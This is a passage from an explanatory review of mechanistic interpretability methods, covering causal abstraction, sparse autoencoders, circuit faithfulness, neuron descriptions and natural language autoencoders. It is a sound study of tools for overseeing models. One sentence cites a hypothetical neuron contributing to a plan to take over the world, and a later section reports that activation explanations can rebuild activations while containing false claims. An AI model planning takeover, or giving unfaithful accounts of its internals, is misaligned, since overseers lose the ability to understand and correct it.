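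In a separate test on a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the most complex map reached over 80% when the network's weights were random. But an algorithm that began by copying the first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of map the researchers tried. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it.

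### Restricting the map and changing the test

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps, which removes many of the false positives. For the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map roughly followed the model's progress at the task and came close to perfect only once training had finished. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

However, linear maps are justified only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some information isn't stored that way. In those cases a linear map might miss a real mechanism, but a more flexible map might find one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,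 which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. The same problem came up earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one.

Comparing the model with a random network is a more practical check. If the same kind of map scores as well on an untrained copy of the model, the score isn't evidence that training produced the mechanism. This check can expose a false positive, and it doesn't require deciding how the network stores information.

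Testing on new kinds of input can also expose a wrong explanation. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The map had apparently relied on the particular names instead of finding a general variable for the giver's position. New sentences with the same names are a weaker test, because the maps did well on those.

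None of these checks guarantees a single answer. Méloux and colleagues used tightly restricted maps that only sorted activations into on and off, and several algorithms still passed. Testing on new inputs may rule out some of these algorithms, but only if they predict different outputs on those inputs.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even with linear maps, researchers can find mechanisms that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in 2023 for subspace patching, in which a researcher swaps the activation along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They argued that the swap can activate a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use.

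For example, a layer could have three activations, where the output is the third plus twice the second. The first activation copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The third also copies the input, and is the only one that normally affects the output.

| What the researcher does | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
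| Runs the network on input 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Runs the network on input 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs it on input 4, with the sum of the first two activations patched from input 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Runs it on input 4, with the first two activations set to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The third row patches along the direction in which the first two activations increase together. Their sum changes from 4 to 10 and their difference stays at 4, so they become 7 and 3. The output becomes exactly what it would be for input 10, and the same would happen for any other pair of inputs. The network doesn't normally use either activation, as the last row shows, but a researcher could easily conclude from the patch that it stores its input in their sum and reads it from there. The patch moves information from an activation that later layers ignore into one that they would respond to.

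Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of their reply was that a direction found this way still lets people predict and manipulate the network's behaviour, which may be all they need. In the example, patching the sum does control the output perfectly. But the sum doesn't normally determine the output, and setting both activations to zero to stop the network from using its input would change nothing. The result is therefore a false positive only if the researcher claims that the sum normally determines the output. Ablating the activations involved, as in the last row, is one way to check that claim.

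### Readable latents in an untrained model

The same question applies to SAEs, because people often take latents with clear descriptions as evidence of what a language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and found that description scores barely fell. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead.

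They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained version with three random ones. The first had the weights from before training began. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. They also included a control that should fail, in which each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so nothing linked repeated uses of the same token. They then scored automatically generated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

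In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control was close to chance. The random models did relatively badly at the smallest size, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts so badly that altering its activations hardly changes its loss.

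The examples suggest why the scores were so high. In a random version of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". Tokens remain distinguishable even when the weights are random, so an SAE can still find latents that respond to particular tokens, and these are easy to describe. The description of the "small" latent is correct, but it would be a false positive to conclude that the latent shows something the model learned.

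Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more tended to have worse descriptions. The spread is only a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. As with causal abstraction, comparing with a random model helps with false positives but doesn't show whether the latents are the only reasonable way to divide up a trained model.

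### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A random control can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but not whether the score ranks two explanations of a trained model correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this for circuits. It defines an objective-level recovery gap as a case where two circuits are the same size, but the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well gets the higher faithfulness score. A better search method can't fix this, because the score itself favours the worse circuit.

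Their faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They measure behaviour on 100 separate prompts, usually by how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer. Here they always use resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt.

Geng and colleagues first tested the score without using any search method. They took existing circuits for 14 tasks, replaced some parts with others from outside the circuit, and compared the results in pairs. Four of the tasks came from previously studied circuits in ordinary language models, including the one for choosing the right name. With resample ablation, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on those four tasks. They then ran each of four automatic circuit-finding methods 30 times per task.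 When they compared the circuits each method found for those four tasks, the worse one scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

The mistakes were often small. In the misranked pairs from the automatic methods, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model an average of one or two percentage points less often than the lower-scoring one. With only 100 test prompts, some gaps of this size are probably due to chance. The two measures also needn't agree perfectly, since a small change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it the same. But some mistakes were serious. In the experiment with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs for ordinary language models had a gap of at least five points.

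Other kinds of ablation made the rankings much less reliable. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, zero-ablation scores ranked the worse edited circuit higher in 53% of pairs, with an average gap of about 26 points. Part of this disagreement is expected, because the faithfulness score here uses zero ablation while the measure of behaviour uses resampling. The disagreement is still a strong reason not to choose circuits by their zero-ablation scores.

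Geng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs its remaining parts receive, so a circuit may score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and, for each pair, tried restoring up to 50 different sets of ablated signals to their normal values. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set that made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

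This is good evidence that the ablated context contributed to these mistakes. It doesn't give researchers a better score, because Geng and colleagues chose the signals knowing which circuit should rank higher, and the same kind of search might also reverse some correct rankings. They present it as a diagnosis, and note that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself.

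### Models with planted mechanisms

The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of small models that researchers built to contain known mechanisms. Tracr, an earlier tool, compiles a program directly into a transformer. Because researchers know the mechanism in each of these models, they can check an explanation against it.

This makes false positives visible. In one InterpBench model, zero ablation misranked the planted circuit and an edited version of it in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Resample ablation misranked about 1% of these pairs, and the differences in agreement were tiny.

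Planted mechanisms also show that reproducing behaviour isn't enough to identify a mechanism. On all ten tasks, circuits found by one automatic method, EAP-IG, matched the full model's answers on average at least as well as the planted circuit did. On nine of them, its 30 runs produced 30 different circuits of the same size. These circuits may share an important core, since the planted circuits in this format include many connections that might matter little. But we can't tell which connections belong to the planted mechanism from the circuits' near-perfect agreement with the model. Geng and colleagues accept the same limit on their own measure of behaviour. A recovery gap therefore shows only that selecting by a score missed the circuit that behaves more like the model, which doesn't establish that it missed the true mechanism.

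Models with planted mechanisms let researchers measure how often a method gives false positives or several different answers, but both problems remain in ordinary networks. Tests on planted models may also make a method look more reliable than it is. In comparisons between pairs of automatically found circuits, resample ablation favoured the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs from ordinary language models, but in 8.7% of pairs from the planted models in InterpBench. This isn't a clean comparison, because the tasks and models differ in other ways too. Still, a method that does well on planted mechanisms also needs testing on ordinary networks.

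## Why does choosing a decomposition assume something about what the parts are?

An ordinary network has no planted mechanism to check against, so researchers must choose how to divide it into parts. A larger version of the colour-and-shape example from Leask and colleagues shows how much that choice can determine about the parts in advance.

Suppose a network sees objects in 10 colours and 10 shapes, with all 100 combinations equally common. It represents each object by adding an arrow for its colour to an arrow for its shape. The 20 arrows have length one and are at right angles to each other. One SAE has 100 latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Another has 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape. Both rebuild every activation perfectly, so we can't use reconstruction error to decide whether the network's parts are whole objects or properties.

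The sparsity penalty again favours whole objects, because the latent values sum to 1.41 for one diagonal arrow and 2 for two arrows at right angles. The number of bits again depends on the code. Naming one latent out of 100 takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and naming two out of 20 takes 8.64. But if the code keeps colours and shapes in separate lists, naming one from each also takes 6.64 bits.

The dictionary also takes up bits. At the precision of the GPT-2 example, each arrow takes 5,376 bits, so the 80 extra arrows for whole objects add about 430,000 bits. With a single list, the larger dictionary saves 2 bits per object, so it breaks even after about 215,000 objects. For the same network, someone with less data than that would conclude that the parts are properties, while someone with more would conclude that they are whole objects.

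### What each method counts as a part

Every decomposition method has to specify what a part is, what makes a set of parts simple, and when a part is unused.

| Method | A part | Simple | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading neurons | One neuron | A short phrase covers what activates it | Its activation is zero or close to it |
| Sparse autoencoder | One direction in a layer's activations | Few latents are on at once | The latent's value is zero |
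| Block-sparse and manifold methods | A group of directions, or a curve or surface within them | Few groups are on at once | The whole group is zero |
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the weights | Few pieces matter for each input | Removing the piece hardly changes the output |

Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane. An SAE, whose parts are single directions, could describe this circle with seven latents, one for each day, or with four that point up, down, left and right, with at most two on at once. A block-sparse method, which switches groups of directions on or off together, could treat the plane as one part and each day as a position inside it. A manifold method would treat the circle itself as the part.

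The best description depends on what the network does with the days. If it works out "two days after Monday" by moving two steps around the circle, the single part is simpler to describe, because the same rotation works from any starting day. With seven latents, the rule becomes seven separate facts. But if the network mostly recalls facts about particular days, such as shops closing early on Sunday, a latent for Sunday is more convenient. Block methods also need an assumption about the size of each group. A yes-or-no property in a two-dimensional group leaves a spare dimension, which training might fill with something unrelated.

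In parameter decomposition, a part counts as "unused" if removing it has hardly any effect on the output. This helps because an activation can be large even when later layers ignore it, as in the dormant pathway example. But researchers still have to decide how much change counts as "hardly any" and, as in any ablation, what to remove and how.

Interpreting a network neuron by neuron assumes that individual neurons are meaningful. Operations like ReLU give some reason to expect this, because they act on each neuron separately. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to apparently unrelated features, even when the features don't overlap. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then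 respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to hold them without superposition. The features look mixed if the neurons are taken as the parts, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them.

### What an SAE's design can and can't find

Two SAEs of the same size can rest on different assumptions about what the parts are. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the assumptions behind three common designs by asking which activations switch a latent on.

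In a standard ReLU SAE, each latent switches on only for activations on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. In a TopK SAE, only the latents whose directions line up best with the activation switch on. This design assumes that concepts differ in direction and that each takes the same number of latents to represent.

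For example, three concepts could lie along directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane, with only one present at a time and its strength ranging from 1 to 3. Take a ReLU latent that points along the middle direction. The weakest example of the middle concept scores 1 on this latent, but the strongest example of either outer concept scores 2.1. Any threshold low enough for the latent to fire on the weak middle example also makes it fire on the strong outer ones, and changing the latent's direction doesn't fix this. A TopK SAE that keeps only the highest-scoring latent can distinguish the middle concept from the others, because the middle direction is the best match for that concept at every strength.

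TopK SAEs do worse when concepts differ in how many dimensions they need. They keep the same number of latents for every input, so a yes-or-no concept gets as many latents as a concept that varies in five independent ways. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for some inputs than for others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, on activations from real models, and on large natural datasets. They report that SAEs systematically missed concepts that broke the SAEs' assumptions. They also designed a new SAE, SpaDE, which allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. They argue that no SAE design is right for every model, and they advise matching the SAE to the way the model organises its concepts. This is hard to do because researchers train SAEs largely to find out what that organisation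 is. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete account of it yet.

### Larger SAEs and repeated runs

Leask and colleagues tested whether the assumptions matter less as dictionaries grow, with large SAEs all learning the same parts. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that none of its parts divides into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

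To test for completeness, the researchers introduced SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, it duplicates something already there, so the researchers use it to replace the latents it resembles. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for latents with the same direction and 0 for latents at right angles. They treated a latent as new if its best match was below 0.7.

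By this rule, 657 latents in the SAE with 1,536 had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match has a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this latent was on than when it was off, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The count depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data, and they used 0.4 for Gemma 2. But adding the new latents did reduce the small SAE's error, so it was incomplete whatever the exact count. The error also fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so even the largest SAE showed no sign of being complete.

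To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the arrows of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It was trained to reconstruct the 49,152 arrows of a large SAE from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each arrow. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such lists make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

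But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the arrows, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. A model that has to distinguish him from Max Planck, another famous German physicist, needs something beyond "famous", "German" and "science". The meta-SAE is also an SAE with its own sparsity assumption, so there is no more reason to think its parts are atoms. The experiment is good evidence that one can sensibly divide many latents further, but it can't show where to stop. Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

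An SAE's decomposition isn't unique even when the SAE's size is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Hindupur and colleagues list this among the results that mismatched assumptions might explain.

The coloured shapes suggest another way it could happen. Suppose an SAE has 25 latents, enough for the 20 properties and five of the combinations. Each combination lowers the penalty by the same amount, so any five would work equally well, and there are about 75 million possible sets. The random starting weights would determine which set it learned. This wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to read off colours and shapes, since every run would have all 20 properties, but it would mislead someone who took a latent for "blue square" as evidence that the network treats blue squares differently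 from red ones.

Training several SAEs and keeping the latents that recur would remove accidents of this kind, but not a bias that all the runs share. If each SAE has room for 100 latents, the penalty favours a separate latent for each of the 100 colour-shape combinations, so these latents could recur in every run even though the network adds colours to shapes.

### Going back to neurons

These problems make it tempting to do without a learned dictionary. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for doing so in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He believes researchers misread the evidence that made them give up on neurons.

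The best-known example of that evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote gave it as an example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

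Cammarata offers a similar account of neurons in language models. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. Under superposition, a neuron would represent unrelated things because they rarely occur together, but in his account a neuron's meanings branch off from each other and stay related.

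In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Qwen3-32B is a newer and larger language model in which each neuron can be positive or negative. He preliminarily estimates that roughly 90% of these sides, or poles, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The estimate appears to count each pole separately. If so, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two successes.

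With a sample of 500, chance would usually move the 70% by no more than about four percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, tools and standards of success. The newer standard also allows a neuron some related meanings, so "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" can count as one meaning.

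Another recent method, *NeuronScope* (2026), would be more likely to count them separately. It uses AI agents to break down a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions, then groups similar ones into clusters and explains each cluster on its own. One version found an average of about five meanings per neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's estimates, since the models and neurons differ. But a method that looks for clusters will tend to find several meanings where a researcher looking for a common theme would tend to find one.

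Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that a technical companion paper will follow. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The same summary quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

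Nanda's other objection, which the Hindustan Times reports, would apply even if all the descriptions were right. Understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. His deliberately odd example is that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also on. The pentagon network has a mild version of this problem, because you couldn't tell from five correct labels what features 1 and 3 do together. Cammarata might reply that understanding the rest of the network would reveal such combinations. He thinks that explaining each neuron makes the others easier to explain, but he calls the suggestion that this might be most of what researchers need highly speculative.

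### Did the reader supply the category?

Cammarata points out that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation. A neuron that responds to 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 would look arbitrary to someone who had never heard of prime numbers. But calling a neuron monosemantic can also be a claim about the observer, because an inventive person can find something that connects almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, are both things that people own, name and pay to have looked after.

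One way to test a category is to check whether it predicts the neuron's responses to images that didn't suggest the category. "Cat faces and car fronts" and "V shapes" give different predictions for the corner of a pool table and for a flat-faced cat. The neuron's response to pool tables counts in favour of "V shapes". The evidence would be stronger if one person wrote down the description first and another, who hadn't seen the neuron's responses, chose the test images.

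One neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses, and some Bengali text, a mixture that looked arbitrary. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali fitted the same pattern once he translated it. He could not have read the connection into the encoded text, because it wasn't visible there. But this is a single example that he chose, so it doesn't show how many neurons would pass such a test.

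Researchers could also measure how easily readers find connections that aren't there. They could mix examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as coming from one, and ask the same person or AI tool for the common theme. If the explainer succeeded almost as often as with real neurons, and the themes predicted new examples equally well, the 70% and 90% estimates would reflect the explainer more than the networks. Comparing a trained model with a random one follows the same reasoning.

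Researchers have to look at what later layers do to show that the network uses the category, because prediction alone doesn't show this. In the network with coloured shapes, they could replace the blue arrow with the red one and see whether the network now treats each blue shape exactly like the red version of that shape. If one replacement works for all 10 shapes, the network handles colour as a separate part. If it works only for squares, "blue square" is a better description, even if colour and shape seem like the natural parts to us.

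As with causal scrubbing, the result depends on having inputs that separate the two properties. Even testing all 100 combinations may not single out one description. "V shape", "pointed contour" and "angle of less than 60 degrees" will often make the same predictions, and the choice between them may depend on which is most convenient for the reader.

### Can description length choose the parts?

The most optimistic answer is that a good enough measure of simplicity can rank the remaining explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to formalize this idea. They separate a model's parts and wiring from the functions those parts compute. Researchers may redraw the wiring and divide the parts differently, as long as the whole still computes the same function, at least approximately. If the new version has a shorter description,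 Gauderis and colleagues call the change a compressive refinement.

Description length can do better on the coloured shapes than the calculation at the start of this section suggests. That calculation left out the bits needed to describe the code, and its answer depended on which code was used. Suppose instead that the sender may use any code but must describe it to the receiver. Stating whether each of the 20 latents is a colour or a shape takes 20 bits, plus a few more to explain the rule. The dictionary of properties then needs 6.64 bits per object, the same as the dictionary of whole objects, and has 80 fewer arrows to describe. Its total description is therefore shorter however much data there is, and it matches how the network was built.

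A well-known theorem in information theory extends this reasoning by showing that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of something in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to translate one language into the other. If one explanation is shorter than another by much more than that, it will be shorter in both languages. But no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case, and translation may well take more bits than the difference in length between two serious candidates.

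People also don't read explanations in a general-purpose computer language. Gauderis and colleagues therefore score an explanation by adding two quantities. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their wiring. The *interpretation cost* is the number of bits needed to connect the parts to concepts the reader already has. They accept that the interpretation cost is subjective.

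The table applies this to a network that recognises the 100 objects, using invented figures. The last row shows the network divided into 12 unfamiliar groupings, such as "red, green or grey", which together identify every object. A newcomer needs a long explanation of each grouping, but a specialist already has a name for it.

| Parts | Representation cost | Interpretation cost for a newcomer | Newcomer's total | Interpretation cost for a specialist | Specialist's total |
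|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 whole objects | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 properties | 250 | 100 | 350 | 100 | 350 |
| 12 unfamiliar groupings | 200 | 480 | 680 | 60 | 260 |

Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a refinement improves an explanation if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Moving from whole objects to properties meets this criterion for both the newcomer and the specialist. Moving from properties to groupings saves 50 bits of representation, but it adds 380 bits of interpretation for the newcomer, so it fails. For the specialist it also saves 40 bits of interpretation, so it passes. The ranking of these two explanations therefore depends on the reader, even though everyone agrees on what the network computes.

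The paper also proves that compression is always an improvement if the code ranks decompositions in the same order as the reader does, so that a decomposition with a shorter description is always at least as easy for the reader to interpret. The proof is short because, under this condition, the interpretation cost never rises when the representation cost falls. In the table, the condition fails for the newcomer, who finds the groupings harder to interpret than the properties even though the groupings have a shorter description. One could fix this by changing the code to give unfamiliar groupings longer descriptions, but that would require knowing which groupings the newcomer finds unfamiliar.

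Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, perhaps because the regularities that help a model with a task are often the ones that people use too. Their proof doesn't assume this conjecture. They also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

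The guarantee therefore still depends on a chosen language. It holds only if the language meets a certain condition, and whether a given code meets it depends on facts about people that can't be calculated from the model alone. Representation cost can still rule out some decompositions. In the example, it correctly rejects the 100 whole objects for both readers, but choosing between the properties and the groupings requires finding out which the intended reader can use.

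## When does a person understand a model, and can that be measured?

We have to test readers to find out which explanation they can use, and the choice of test depends on what a person who understands a model should be able to do.

### What understanding could require

A person who understands a network might be able to predict its output on new inputs, answer "what if" questions about it, change it in an intended way, or say why it behaves as it does. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, even for Gross and colleagues' max-of-K model. Someone who knows only that the model learned to output the largest of four numbers will predict it correctly on about 99.9% of inputs without knowing how it finds that number.

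Now suppose an experimenter forces the model's attention head to attend equally to all four numbers, and enters 62, 30, 30 and 10. Knowing the task doesn't help predict the output. Someone who knows that the head copies whatever it attends to, and normally favours large numbers, would expect the model to output 30, because the two 30s together get half the attention. They could also infer that reversing the head's preference would make the model output the smallest number.

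Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. For a neural network, they measure accuracy by explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the outputs to match. A program that sorts four numbers and returns the last one has the same output as the max-of-K model almost every time, but the model doesn't sort anything, so the program's intermediate steps don't match the model's.

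This definition is stricter than most of the scores in use, but it still requires a rule for matching the steps of an explanation to activations, and that rule depends on how one divides the network into parts. The definition also doesn't guarantee a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found 24 that fit every activation in one small circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and aims. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

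Researchers can directly score a person's predictions about a model, answers to "what if" questions and attempts to change the model in an intended way, because all three can be right or wrong. It is harder to score whether the person understands why the model does something, because researchers have to infer this from what the person says and does.

### A language model as the reader

Testing people is slow, so most researchers test descriptions on a language model instead. For the detection score from earlier sections, the model predicts only whether a latent is active in a passage. In a finer version, it predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

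For example, suppose the description is "words for a small size" and the tokens are "tiny", "house", "little" and "lake". The language model predicts activations of 9, 0, 9 and 0, but the real ones are 8, 0, 0 and 0, because the latent responds only to "tiny". The correlation between the two lists is 0.58. If the description were "the word *tiny*", the model would predict 9, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation would be 1.

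The result depends heavily on which text the researcher uses. AI Frontiers recounts a 2021 finding about BERT, an early language model, that became known as an interpretability illusion. Researchers collected the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly and found a compelling pattern. In another dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. Testing the description on new sentences from the first dataset would probably not have exposed the mistake.

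Descriptions also tend to leave out exceptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested automatic description methods on more than 2,000 functions whose rules were already known. One function might return a country's capital, unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". For functions like this, a language model read the description and chose which of three input-output pairs fitted it. The best method, which could run its own experiments on a function before describing it, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions usually captured the overall behaviour and missed local details. Current language models would probably fail less often, but a description that omitted the South American exception would still get full marks if no South American country appeared in the test pairs.

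### Putting the descriptions back into the model

A stricter test uses the predicted activations to run the original model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents to imitate the layer's MLP, with 32 latents active on each token.
2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.
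3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read each description alongside a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token.
4. They rescaled the ratings to match the typical distribution of the latent's real activations, and kept the 32 largest.
5. They used these values to compute the layer's output, ran the rest of Pythia, and measured its loss on the next token.

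This is a loss-based score, but it depends on the human-readable text. If the descriptions are wrong or vague, the predicted activations are wrong and the loss goes up. Gao and colleagues' earlier test on GPT-2 small had the same design but used text patterns instead of sentences.

The descriptions did badly. Even with its real activations, the transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. When all the activations came from descriptions, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10–15%, about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. Describing every latent as "never active" would have been only slightly worse. An SAE on the same layer gave similar results. The rewritten model did beat the zero baseline when Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to the empirical distribution of activations. They expect that more calibration data would help, but they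 couldn't afford to test this.

They attribute the failure mainly to descriptions that aren't specific enough. On average, the reader correctly recognised an inactive latent about 80% of the time. A detection test would hide how much these errors matter because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive examples. A reader that also recognised 90% of active latents would score 85%. But on any token, only 32 of the 32,768 latents are active, so wrongly switching on 20% of the others adds more than 6,500 false alarms. Even if the reader recognised 99% of inactive latents, there would be about 330 false alarms, roughly ten times the number of active latents. Rescaling removes many of the false alarms, but it also switches off some latents that the reader had correctly identified as active.

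Some of the errors may be due to the reader, Llama 3 8B, which is a small model from 2024. A better reader, or descriptions that include when a latent stays off, might raise the score. The result is still strong evidence that a description can do well on a detection test and be far too vague to replace the latent.

### Training a model to write the explanations

More recent methods train the model that writes an explanation together with the model that reads it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the training loss as the squared distance between the original activation and the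 rebuilt one, the same reconstruction error that SAEs use. English text replaces the SAE's list of active latents.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction to the method, explains why the method uses a second model. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly, but they can measure how well the second model rebuilds the activation from it. Anthropic also reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. Understanding a model should make this kind of repair possible, but a single case can't show how often the explanations help or whether another method would have found the same data.

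A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still contain false claims. If someone asks you to find "the tall dentist in the red hat" in a crowd, you can find the right person by his height and hat even if he isn't a dentist. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for activations from 40 conversations. A scoring model ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same account with one, two or four claims made false, the model ranked the true account higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

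According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the method's inventors warned that nothing in its objective forces the explanations to be faithful. That paper instead judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. How training starts may add to the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both models first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text the target model had just read. A good summary could help rebuild the activation without describing what the model does with the text.

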